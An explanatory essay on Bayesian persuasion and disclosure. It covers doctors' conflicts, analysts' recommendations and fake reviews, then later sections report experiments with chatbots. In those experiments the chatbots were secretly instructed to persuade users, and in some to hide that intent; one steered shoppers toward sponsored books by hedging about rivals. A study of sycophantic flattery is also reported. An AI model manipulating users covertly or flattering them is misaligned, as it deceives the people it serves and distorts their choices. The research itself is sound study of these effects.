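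Evidence from hospitals suggests that disclosure often changes little. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and Robertson (2021) report a field experiment with 1,903 patients at an American academic hospital, some of whom received written information about their doctors' financial ties to industry. According to Deck and Tracy, the information made patients more aware of these ties but did not affect whether they kept their appointments or how much they said they trusted their doctors. The patients had already chosen their doctors and may have had good reasons to trust them, so the result does not prove that they discounted their doctors too little.

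Laws that make payments public can influence doctors and drug companies even if few patients read the disclosures. Deck and Tracy cite a study that found a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, including generic versions. Some of these cuts may not have benefited patients, since some patients probably needed the drugs. Another study they cite found that state laws requiring public posting reduced payments to physicians who had accepted less than $100, while payments to those who had accepted more rose.

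## Learning a sender's policy from experience

A client who knows that her adviser earns a commission still doesn't know how often the commission changes his advice. She could try to find out by keeping a tally of what he recommends and how it turns out.

### How many cases a receiver needs

Suppose again that half of all products are good, and that a seller praises every good product and some share of the bad ones. To learn that share, a buyer has to find out which products were bad, keep this seller's record separate from other sellers', and see enough cases. The seller also has to stick to one policy while she counts.

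Say she wants to know whether he praises 40 percent of bad products or 60 percent. Researchers usually want a test to raise a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time and to detect a real difference 80 percent of the time. By those standards she needs to check about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.24 / 0.2² ≈ 47

bad products. Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that match the two standards, 0.24 is the variance of a single yes-or-no case (0.4 × 0.6), and 0.2 is the gap between the two rates. A Bayesian who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely, and stops once she is at least 95 percent sure, needs 37 on average. A handful of cases is enough to tell a seller who almost never lies from one who almost always does.

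In practice the buyer has to check about 94 products to find 47 bad ones, since half are good. If the seller deals in ten kinds of product and lies at a different rate about each, she needs ten times as many. If she buys only what he praises, she never sees the bad products he was honest about. She then has to infer his lying rate from the share of praised products that are bad, which is 29 percent at the lower lying rate and 38 percent at the higher one. Telling those apart takes about 210 purchases.

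Instead of learning the seller's policy, a buyer could count how often praised products turn out to be good. The receivers in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game seem to have learned this way what to guess when the sender stayed silent. But the count goes out of date when the mix of products changes. Suppose the seller praises every good product and 60 percent of bad ones. The probability that a praised product is good is then 0.625 when half of products are good and 0.29 when a fifth are. Only a buyer who knows the 60 percent figure can work out the second probability from the first.

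Treating different senders as one also leads to errors. Suppose one seller praises 20 percent of bad products and another praises all of them. A buyer who keeps a single record for both will put the probability that a praised product is good at 0.625, when it should be 0.83 for the first seller and 0.5 for the second. The same problem arises when a sender changes his policy. For example, a company may replace an AI model before a user has checked 47 of its answers.

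### Investors and stock analysts

The stock market offers better conditions for learning than most settings. Analysts at brokerage firms publish recommendations that range from "strong buy" to "strong sell", and anyone can look up how the share price moved afterward. Analysts have reasons to be too positive. Any investor can act on a "buy", but a "sell" is useful mainly to current owners, and companies may stop talking to analysts who criticize them. The pressure is greater on "affiliated" analysts, whose bank also earns fees for selling the company's shares to the public.

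In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (working paper 2004, final version 2007), Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested whether investors allow for analysts' incentives. Of 121,130 recommendations from 1993 to 2002, fewer than 5 percent were "sell" or "strong sell". Affiliated analysts said "buy" or "strong buy" 72 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for unaffiliated analysts.

For each recommendation between February 1994 and July 2001, the researchers measured whether traders pressing for an immediate deal were mainly buying or selling on the day of the recommendation and the day after. They attributed trades below $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions. The table shows how many standard deviations the balance between buying and selling moved from its usual level for that stock. Positive numbers mean more net buying than usual.

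| Recommendation | Large trades, unaffiliated analyst | Large trades, affiliated analyst | Small trades, unaffiliated analyst | Small trades, affiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | 0.112 | −0.017 | 0.243 | 0.220 |
| Buy | 0.011 | −0.057 | 0.134 | 0.147 |
| Hold | −0.091 | −0.092 | 0.007 | 0.012 |

Large investors read each of these recommendations as one step worse than its wording. They sold after a "hold", did nothing unusual after an unaffiliated "buy", and bought only after a "strong buy" from an unaffiliated analyst. Small investors took the words literally, and affiliation made no significant difference to their response to any of the three.

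Small investors earned less as a result. Large trades earned 4 to 5 percentage points a year more per dollar than small ones. Over a year, a portfolio that took every recommendation literally fell short of its benchmark by 4.5 percent for unaffiliated analysts and 17.8 percent for affiliated ones. The 17.8 percent figure probably exaggerates the harm, because the benchmark assumes that recommended stocks will perform as well as they did the previous year. Among companies that had recently issued shares, following affiliated analysts literally earned 11.5 percent, and following unaffiliated analysts literally earned 13.8 percent. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Analyze this* (2006) describes another study, of more than 50,000 analyst reports from 1993 to 1999, in which larger traders again made more money from analysts' advice.

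Small investors may not have known which analysts were affiliated, since finding out takes effort. That could explain why they treated affiliated and unaffiliated analysts alike, but not why they bought after an ordinary "buy", because anyone who follows recommendations can see that analysts hardly ever say "sell". Small investors could also have turned to the 105 of 382 brokerage firms that never underwrote share issues, whose analysts were the least optimistic. If anything, they responded less to those firms' "buy" recommendations than to other firms'.

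Malmendier and Shanthikumar also examined whether institutions had traded early on advance word of recommendations. They found no sign of this in the week before a recommendation, and large trades peaked on the day itself. The main pattern also held among analysts whom a trade magazine ranked as the best, and among those who were affiliated at some times and unaffiliated at others, so small investors had not merely picked worse analysts.

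The data still provide little evidence about any one person. Trade size is only a rough guide to who is trading. Individuals who distrusted analysts also may not have traded at all, in which case the small trades come disproportionately from people who believed the advice.

Small investors' reactions showed the same pattern in every year from 1994 to 2001, with no clear trend, which suggests they were not learning from experience. One reason may be that share prices are noisy feedback. Suppose recommended stocks trail the market by 4.5 percentage points a year on average, and the standard deviation of a single stock's return relative to the market is 35 points. By the same standards as before, an investor would need about 475 recommendations to detect the shortfall.

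Small investors changed how they traded on analysts' recommendations after a scandal. Press coverage of analysts' conflicts rose sharply from August 2001, and in May 2002 the investment bank Merrill Lynch reached an initial settlement with the state of New York. The public learned that Merrill's analyst Henry Blodget had privately called stocks "crap" while promoting them. From then on, small investors sold after "hold" recommendations and bought after "buy" recommendations from firms that never underwrote. They seem to have learned more from news about what analysts really thought than from years of returns. But analysts were changing too. Those whose firms had recently underwritten a company's shares issued 154 "sell" and "strong sell" recommendations on such companies, 69 of them in 2002.

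Regulators and major banks then agreed on the Global Settlement of 2003. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) found that affiliated analysts became much less biased at the banks that regulators had sanctioned, but stayed biased at other banks. An investor who had learned to discount all affiliated analysts would now have discounted some of them too much. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* reports on a study of 3,563 "top picks", the stocks analysts named as their favorites, from 1999 to 2016. The companies picked were more likely to be clients of the analyst's bank, yet the picks were better investments than ordinary "buy" recommendations, so an investor who judged them by the conflict of interest alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

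### Fake reviews

Online shoppers get plenty of practice reading reviews, some of which sellers have paid for. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) had 10,000 British adults shop on a site that looked like Amazon. Each chose one of five equally priced headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners and had a chance of winning it. The consumer group Which? had tested all five and rated one a "Best Buy" and one a "Don't Buy", but shoppers did not see these ratings. The researchers added fake reviews to the "Don't Buy" product.

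| What shoppers saw | Share who chose the "Don't Buy" product |
|---|---|
| No fake reviews | 10.5% |
| Inflated star ratings | 16.3% |
| Inflated stars and fake written reviews | 23.1% |
| Inflated stars and clumsy fake reviews | 21.5% |
| Inflated stars, fake written reviews and the site's endorsement | 24.8% |
| The same, with a warning | 18.9% |

Some of the clumsy reviews praised a face cream, and in others the reviewer admitted that the seller had offered a reward. Anyone who read them could see the seller's policy, but the reviews worked almost as well as the more careful fakes.

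Fake reviews did more harm to shoppers who used Amazon more than once a month than to those who used it less. The frequent users also finished about 30 seconds sooner and were more likely to say that they had relied on ratings and reviews. This comparison counts against the idea that shoppers learn from experience to avoid being misled by fake reviews, but it does not prove that experience makes anyone more credulous, because people who rely on reviews may shop online more.

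Direct teaching helped more. A banner at the top of the page warned that some reviews might be fake and gave tips for spotting them. To measure the benefit, Akesson and colleagues asked another 1,000 people, who had seen the Which? results, what each product was worth to them. By this measure, fake reviews and the endorsement cost the average shopper about £7, and the banner recovered about £3, or 44 percent of the loss. The gain was not significant at the 5 percent level on one of the researchers' two versions of the measure. The banner moved people from the worst product to the mediocre ones but did not lead more of them to the best. Because the banner was on the screen while they chose, the experiment doesn't show whether they would remember the lesson on their next visit.

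A shopper rarely sees the same reviewer twice, so at best she can learn how common fakes are overall. She will then trust fake reviews too much and honest ones too little. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) estimated the harm from each error on Amazon. They identified products whose sellers bought fake reviews and ran a survey with financial incentives to measure how common shoppers thought such reviews were. In their model of the market, most of the harm comes from shoppers believing fake reviews. Mistrust also leads to bad purchases, but it makes sellers compete harder on price, which offsets most of the resulting harm to consumers.

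### What a receiver could learn in principle

Theorists have asked how well a receiver can do if she sees the truth after every message. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who keeps to one policy without announcing it. For each message, the receiver counts how often each state turned out to be true, treats those frequencies as her posterior, and chooses the best action. If the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then after k rounds he loses at most

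Σ √(p(m)/k) × v(m)/d(m)

compared with a sender whose policy the receiver knows. The sum runs over messages, p(m) is how often he sends message m, v(m) measures how uncertain the state remains after it, and d(m) is the distance between the correct posterior and the nearest belief at which she would change her action. The loss tends to be small when he uses few messages and when each message points clearly to one action.

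The prosecutor's textbook policy therefore works badly on a judge who has to learn it. It brings her posterior to exactly 0.5, where d is zero and the formula gives no guarantee. Suppose she has learned the truth behind 50 "guilty" reports and convicts if at least half were correct. Her count will reach half only 56 percent of the time, so his conviction rate falls from 60 to about 33 percent. If he calls only 2 in 7 innocent defendants "guilty", his reports are right 60 percent of the time. He then accuses only half of all defendants, but she convicts on 94 percent of his accusations, so his conviction rate is about 47 percent. A judge who learns by counting gives him a reason to be more honest, as skeptical receivers gave senders in the laboratory.

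Probine and colleagues also simulated a city planner who sends safety alerts to visitors. The planner's best policy relied on four alerts when visitors knew the policy, but a policy that relied on two worked better when visitors had to learn it over 100 rounds. Learning can become very slow when there are many possible states. In a family of games that the researchers designed to be difficult, the number of rounds needed to come within 1/n of the best payoff grows at least in proportion to n⁴, where n is the number of states.

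Senders can also hide part of the evidence. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that sponsors reported results on time for only 41 percent of 4,209 clinical trials that American law required them to report. In their model, a sender runs one public test and may run others in secret. Secret tests don't harm a receiver who knows how many the sender can run, because the sender can run that many uninformative tests and publish them all to prove that he is hiding nothing. The harm comes from uncertainty about that number. Suppose a public test leaves the receiver's belief that a drug works at 0.5, and half of companies can secretly run a second, conclusive test, which they publish only if the drug works. If she sees no second test, her belief should fall to 0.33, but it stays at 0.5 if she assumes that none was run.

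*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* gives an example in which every test is secret. Half of products are good, and a customer gains 1 from adopting a good one and loses 3 from adopting a bad one, so she should adopt only if she is at least 75 percent sure that the product is good. A good product always passes the company's test, and a bad one passes a fifth of the time on each run. Half of companies can run the test once, a quarter twice, an eighth three times, and so on. Each company runs the test as many times as it can and publishes a single pass if it gets one. A customer who treats that pass as the result of a single test would conclude that the product is good with probability 0.83. The correct probability is 0.75, because some companies with bad products get more than one chance to pass.

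The customer adopts either way, so she loses nothing here by taking the pass at face value. But a company that expected her to do so could switch to an easier test, which bad products pass a third of the time. She would then put the probability that a product with a published pass is good at 0.75, when it would be only two-thirds, and she would lose an average of a third of a unit per adoption.

A receiver can protect herself by tracking outcomes, even though she never sees the hidden tests or knows how many each company ran. If she finds out which adopted products were good, she can count how often a published pass was right. Distinguishing a rate of 0.75 from one of 0.83 by the usual statistical standards takes about 173 products, and the count is reliable only if the companies don't change their tests in the meantime.

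### When the outcomes stay hidden

Collecting more messages is no substitute for learning the truth. Suppose a seller praises 80 percent of his products. Half of them could be good, with the seller praising all of those and 60 percent of the bad ones, or 80 percent could be good and the seller honest. The probability that a praised product is good is 0.625 in the first case and 1 in the second, but a buyer would hear praise equally often in both. From messages alone, a receiver can learn only how often each message is sent, P(m), and many combinations of prior and policy can produce the same frequencies.

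Knowing the prior would help a buyer. An investor could have reasoned that far more than 5 percent of stocks do worse than the market each year, so analysts who said "sell" less than 5 percent of the time must be holding back bad news. A credulous buyer who doesn't know the prior can even find false evidence that the seller is honest. If her beliefs about his products came from him, and she checks his claims against those beliefs, his record will look perfect.

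Distrust can also prevent receivers from seeing outcomes. Suppose a good product is worth 1, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is 0.55. If a praised product has a 0.625 probability of being good, it is worth buying. A credulous buyer buys praised products and gradually learns that three in eight are bad. A buyer who thinks praise is uninformative still puts the probability at 0.5, so she never buys and never learns that she is wrong. Experience is therefore more likely to correct too much trust than too little, if buyers can judge quality after buying.

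People often cannot tell from experience whether a sender's claim was true. Someone who takes a useless supplement and recovers from a cold doesn't know that she would have recovered anyway. A shopper who bought the worst of five headphones may find them acceptable because she never hears the other four. Organizations like Which? can test all five. A tester who checked 94 of a seller's products at random, including ones he did not praise, could estimate his lying rate once and publish it for every buyer.

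## Experiments on persuasion by AI chatbots

The company or campaign that runs a chatbot usually gives it written instructions that users do not see. Experimenters can show these instructions to some users and hide them from others without changing the chatbot. This is hard to do with human advisers, who often change their advice when they have to disclose a motive, as they did in the coin and house experiments. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether disclosure protects people from a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. Disclosure halved one chatbot's effect and barely reduced the other's.

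### A political chatbot with its instructions on display

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 British adults to rate their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra and rated the policy again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, without revealing that goal.

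One group saw a plain chat window. Another first saw a card with an "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then banners during the chat saying that they were talking to an AI. For a third group, the card also included a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, the policy it would argue for, the part of its instructions containing this goal and the order to hide it, and a note that it would use facts, data and expert opinions. The chatbot's server never received participants' group assignments, so the chatbot could not adapt to the disclosure.

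Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the fuller card. After adjusting for people's initial views, the researchers could rule out an effect of the AI label larger than about 2 points in either direction. The label probably made little difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In the group without a label, 98 percent knew this, and 29.5 percent incorrectly recalled seeing a label.

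The researchers estimate that the fuller card reduced persuasion on all 60 policies. At the end, 79 percent of the people who had seen it remembered its warning. In an exploratory analysis, the estimated reduction was 8.6 points among those who remembered the warning, compared with about 6.7 points among everyone who saw the card.

People who saw the fuller card also argued back more, with 15.5 percent openly disagreeing with the chatbot in their messages, compared with 7.1 percent of people who saw no disclosure. They rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative and favored harsher penalties for the campaign behind it, but they were not significantly angrier. This looks more like scrutiny than like the resentment that late sponsorship labels seem to cause. However, the researchers asked about counterarguing only after the second rating, so they cannot show that counterarguing caused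 the smaller shift.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the card's parts. People may also stop noticing such cards after seeing many of them, and a card doesn't protect anyone if the operator misreports the instructions. Participants had to stay for at least two rounds, whereas people outside an experiment could close the window as soon as they read the warning.

### How far should the arguments have moved people?

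The card moved people in the direction a sophisticated Bayesian receiver would have moved, but nobody knows whether 6.3 points was too much, too little or about right. The chatbot's arguments contained real evidence. An automated fact-checking procedure found 12,681 factual claims in the conversations and rated 95.7 percent of them accurate. A sophisticated receiver would therefore often have changed her mind somewhat.

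A sophisticated Bayesian would have ignored the chatbot's support for the policy, because it would have argued for whichever policy the researchers assigned. She would have given its facts some weight, but less than the same facts from a neutral source. In the earlier example, an adviser has room for only two of five facts about a treatment and reports two favorable ones. A patient who thinks he picked them at random raises her estimate of the number of favorable facts from 2.5 to 3.5. If she knows that he picks favorable facts whenever he can, she should raise it only to 2.9, an increase about 60 percent smaller.

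A patient who reduced her shift in opinion by only half would still be slightly too trusting. Someone who already suspected that the evidence was one-sided should reduce it by less, and many participants probably had that suspicion. Even without a disclosure, people leaned toward agreeing that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, averaging about 4.6 on a seven-point scale. An experimenter could get closer to the benchmark by comparing participants with people who had read a balanced summary of the same evidence.

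### A shopping assistant with sponsored books

A shopping experiment offers a clearer benchmark. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book they expected to receive from a catalog of 5,495 real titles. The software randomly assigned a fifth of the displayed books to be sponsored.

Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models and showed five books per request, one of them sponsored. In one chatbot group, the chatbot put the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally. In the other three, it had instructions to steer people toward the sponsored book. The first of these three groups got no disclosure. The second read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and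 saw a "Sponsored" label on them. In the third, the chatbot also had instructions to keep people from noticing the persuasion.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed the study's purpose and which books were sponsored, and let participants decide again.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book before the debriefing | Kept the book after it |
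|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasive chatbot, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Persuasive chatbot, hidden intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

(The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as favored that were in fact sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.)

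Chatting by itself made little difference, since the neutral chatbot and the search page produced similar choices. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. No model was significantly more persuasive than another after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

The detection scores are low mainly because most people noticed no bias. Those who noticed one in the persuasive chatbot without labels usually identified it correctly, and 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored.

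The chatbot promoted sponsored books partly by casting doubt on the others. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and it attached caveats to the other books far more often. It rarely gave outright false praise. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot hedged most about the alternatives, although this is only a correlation. A shopper watching for exaggerated praise could easily miss a lukewarm sentence about a rival book.

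When the chatbot hid its intent, people chose sponsored books about a third less often. It wrote shorter and more even descriptions, and differences in what it wrote statistically account for almost all of the drop. If shoppers become better at noticing bias, companies may therefore have to accept weaker persuasion to avoid detection. But even when hiding its intent, the chatbot got nearly twice as many people to choose sponsored books as the search page did, and only about one in seven of them noticed any bias.

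### What would a sophisticated shopper have chosen?

The software assigned sponsorship at random, and the chatbot would have praised whichever of the five books was sponsored, so its praise gave no information about a book's quality. A Bayesian shopper who knew this policy would ignore the praise and, having learned nothing else from the descriptions, would choose the sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

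If every participant either followed the chatbot or chose without regard to sponsorship, and a share s followed it, then the share choosing a sponsored book would be s + 0.2(1 − s). The observed rates then imply that about half of participants followed the persuasive chatbot without labels, 44 percent followed the one with labels, and 26 percent followed the one that hid its intent. By this standard, people discounted the chatbots' recommendations far too little.

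However, the 20 percent figure is too low if the descriptions contained useful information. Suppose each of the five books has a 60 percent chance of suiting the shopper. She can work out from the long description of the sponsored book whether it suits her, but she learns nothing from the short descriptions of the others. If the sponsored book suits her, she should take it, because any other book has only a 60 percent chance of doing so. If it doesn't, she should take one of the others. So she chooses the sponsored book 60 percent of the time, almost as often as participants did, even though she ignores all the praise.

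Attention complicates the comparison in a similar way. Someone who has little time and expects to like most of the books might sensibly settle for the one she has read most about.

The experiment therefore shows that an instruction to persuade changes which books people choose, but not how much of that change was a mistake. Settling that would require measuring how well the chosen books suited their readers. Participants' confidence that they had chosen a suitable book hardly differed between the five groups, with averages between 3.76 and 3.85 on a five-point scale, but they had not yet read the books.

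The debriefing provides only a rough check. About 152 people had kept their book after talking to the persuasive chatbot without labels. When they learned what it had been doing, 26 of them switched to the dollar, while five people who had chosen the dollar switched to the book. Most of those who had kept a book still wanted it, but they could choose only between that book and $1, so the result does not show whether they would have picked a different title if they had known about the chatbot's instructions from the start.

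### Why disclosure worked in one experiment and hardly in the other

The political card cut persuasion by about half. In the bookshop, the warning and labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, or 14 percent of the amount by which that share exceeded the 20 percent baseline. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4. Even a drop of 15 points would be only 37 percent of the excess. Salvi and colleagues tested the persuasive chatbot without labels in January and with labels in February, so they did not randomly assign people from the same pool to these two groups.

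One likely reason is that the two disclosures covered different things. The political card stated what the chatbot would try to persuade people of, how it would argue and that it would hide its purpose. The bookshop disclosed which products the chatbot would promote, but not that it would make the unlabeled books sound less appealing. A shopper could lower their estimate of the labeled book and still accept the chatbot's caveats about the other four. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to what the chatbot said. This would explain why only 40 percent of them reported any bias, although some may not have considered an openly labeled recommendation biased.

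How each experiment measured persuasion may matter just as much. Suppose a shopper would rate each of five unfamiliar books at 5 out of 10, and the chatbot's praise raises the sponsored one to 9. If a label makes her discount the praise by half, her rating falls to 7, but she still chooses that book. She would be indifferent only if she discounted the praise completely. The political experiment used a 100-point scale, which records partial discounting that may not change a choice among five books. The labels may therefore have changed shoppers' opinions of the sponsored books much more than their choices.

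People who distrusted the chatbot in the political experiment could also keep their earlier opinion of the policy, whereas shoppers who distrusted it still had to choose one of five books, and most of what they knew about the books came from the chatbot. Shoppers also had little reason to make an effort, since about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had picked.

An experimenter could test which of these differences matters by showing shoppers the chatbot's instructions and asking them to rate every book before they choose. This test would still not show how the sender would react to disclosure. The chatbot in the bookshop used much the same tactics with labels as without, apart from occasionally presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. But a company that had to publish its chatbot's instructions could rewrite them to look harmless or to compensate for users'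 distrust.

### Labels that name the source

Other experiments also find that people are about as persuaded by a message when they think an AI wrote it as when they think a human did. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose 1 point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and practically the same amount with the AI label as with no label. Almost 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief in the label cannot explain the result.

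In conversations, too, it made no clear difference whether the chatbot was presented as an AI or an expert. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. They told participants that they would be talking to either an AI or an "expert", and in both cases a chatbot argued against the belief. The conversations lowered confidence in conspiracy theories by about 10 points out of 100 and in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45 percent later wrote about their partner as if it were human, while 21 percent suspected an AI.

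These results do not show that people fail to discount strategic senders. A label naming the source should change a Bayesian's belief only if she thinks an AI and a human expert would choose their arguments differently. If she expects both to present the best case for a policy, she should react to the same text in the same way, whichever label it has. Readers also can't tell from an AI label who instructed the system or what the instructions were.

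In some studies, people do rate a message or its source lower when told that an AI wrote the message. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI instead of a human. In another experiment, revealing AI authorship made the source seem less competent but did not change how good people thought the advice was or whether they intended to use it.

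Conversations about conspiracy theories also provide some contrary evidence. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) studied 554 people, whose belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human, according to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. If the chatbot's corrections were sound, the people who recognized it as an AI may have trusted it too little.

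### Warnings that an AI system is biased

A warning about bias comes closer to describing a policy, but it can lead people to discount too much. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. ChatGPT was instructed to be truthful and argued against the view for three rounds.

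Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources favoring the party they opposed. A stronger warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 points after the milder warning, and by 0.86 points after the stronger one. The drop after the stronger warning was 28 percent smaller than the drop without a warning. People who got the stronger warning also wrote and argued more.

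Democrats and Republicans each read a warning that the chatbot favored the other party's sources, but both groups talked to the same model under the same instructions, so at least one warning was misleading. The chatbot was defending the consensus among economists, so many of the people who resisted it probably ended up further from the truth.

The warnings also worked whether or not the mistaken view was one that the participant's own party tends to hold. A Bayesian would distinguish between these cases. A Republican who thinks that ChatGPT leans left should be wary when it denies that tax cuts pay for themselves, but should trust it more when it criticizes rent control, which is more popular on the left, because that criticism goes against its supposed bias. Participants seem to have taken the warning as a reason to distrust ChatGPT in general, although some of that distrust could be justified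 if they believed that biased training makes a system less accurate on every subject.

Warnings can also protect people from errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told participants in a medical task how reliable an AI system's recommendations were, giving some people its accuracy and others its risk of error. People who were told the risk of error followed fewer wrong recommendations and picked up less of the system's bias. But both messages gave the same information, so a Bayesian would respond to them identically. The wording seems to have affected how much people thought about errors as well as what they knew about them. Following fewer wrong recommendations is a clear gain only if people still follow the right ones.

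AI writing assistants may be harder to guard against, because their suggestions become part of the user's own text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favored one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

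People may accept such distortions even when they know about them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 2,939 people to write paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. Readers thought the writers held stronger opinions and were more competent when they had used AI. Another group of readers found AI-assisted writing more persuasive when the AI had distorted the writers' opinions more. The writers objected to many of these distortions, yet they preferred the AI-assisted text even when the researchers made them aware of the problem. This preference may not be a failure to discount, since a writer may reasonably accept some distortion in return for a better paragraph. But awareness alone may not keep a slanted assistant's wording out of public debate.

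### Do users see through flattery?

A chatbot may also tell users what they want to hear without a sponsor or campaign behind it. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that they measure it in different ways, including whether the chatbot agrees with false claims, approves of a user's conduct in a quarrel, or fails to question how a user describes a situation.

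Suppose a chatbot approves of 95 percent of good plans and 75 percent of bad ones, and half of all plans are good. Its approval should raise a user's belief that her plan is good from 0.5 to only 0.56, while an objection should lower it to 0.17. A user who understood this would give little weight to the chatbot's approval and much more to its objections.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how sycophantic advice affects choices. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 tasks, including investing money, forecasting share prices and dividing a sum with a stranger. Participants stated their initial leaning, and some then discussed the task with a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot flattered them and offered 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Talking to it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard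 deviations, although most of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would push people further in the direction they already favored. It also made people slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

This result would be expected if users discounted agreement and took objections seriously, but it could also have come from credulous users. Someone leaning toward a choice probably already knows some reasons for it, so the chatbot's supporting arguments may add little. More than a third of its arguments were still against that choice, and those were more likely to be new to the user. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise attribute the result to useful information that outweighed the flattery.

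When the researchers made the chatbot much more sycophantic, the gap narrowed less, so users did not fully correct for its slant. But even this version did not leave people significantly further apart than deciding without a chatbot. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, which suggests that many noticed the excessive flattery. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after talking to the ordinary chatbot. They showed no sign of being more vulnerable, unlike the frequent Amazon shoppers who were more easily misled by fake reviews, but people who use AI often may differ from others in many ways.

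Flattery may do more harm when people ask about their own behavior. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair the relationship than people whose chatbot was designed not to be sycophantic. This comparison does not show how either group would have behaved without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite Sun and Wang (2026), who found that a chatbot gained trust when it agreed with users without flattering them. Users may be more suspicious of compliments than of agreement alone.

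Some users discount a flattering chatbot's feedback, as theory says they should. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT. In about 1.3 percent of them, users complained that its feedback had become meaningless because it would endorse any position. Another 9.5 percent raised serious concerns, such as that ChatGPT might validate harmful thoughts, while some users welcomed its support as a kind of therapy. These figures reflect only what people chose to write about, so the share of users who recognize flattery could be much higher or lower.

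## Whether users can know an AI system's signaling policy

The researchers who ran the political and bookshop experiments wrote the chatbots' instructions, so they knew far more about the policies than an ordinary user would. Even so, the bookshop team had to analyze the conversations to find out how its chatbot steered people.

### What the policy consists of

The prosecutor's policy, σ(m|θ), covered two states and two messages. A chatbot's policy has more inputs:

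σ(m | θ, u, h, s, v).

Here m is the text of a reply, θ the facts, u what the system knows about the user, h the conversation so far, s the instructions the user cannot see, and v the version of the model. For each combination of the last five, the policy gives a probability for every possible reply, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. The facts can affect a reply only through the model's training, the documents it looks up and what the user tells it. A chatbot may therefore recommend a useless product out of ignorance as well as bias. Under Bayes' rule, only the frequency of such recommendations matters, not their cause.

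A user can sort replies into a few kinds, such as "recommends" and "advises against", rather than work out the probability of every text. If she can't see a chatbot's instructions, she can average over the ones it might have, weighting each by how common it is.

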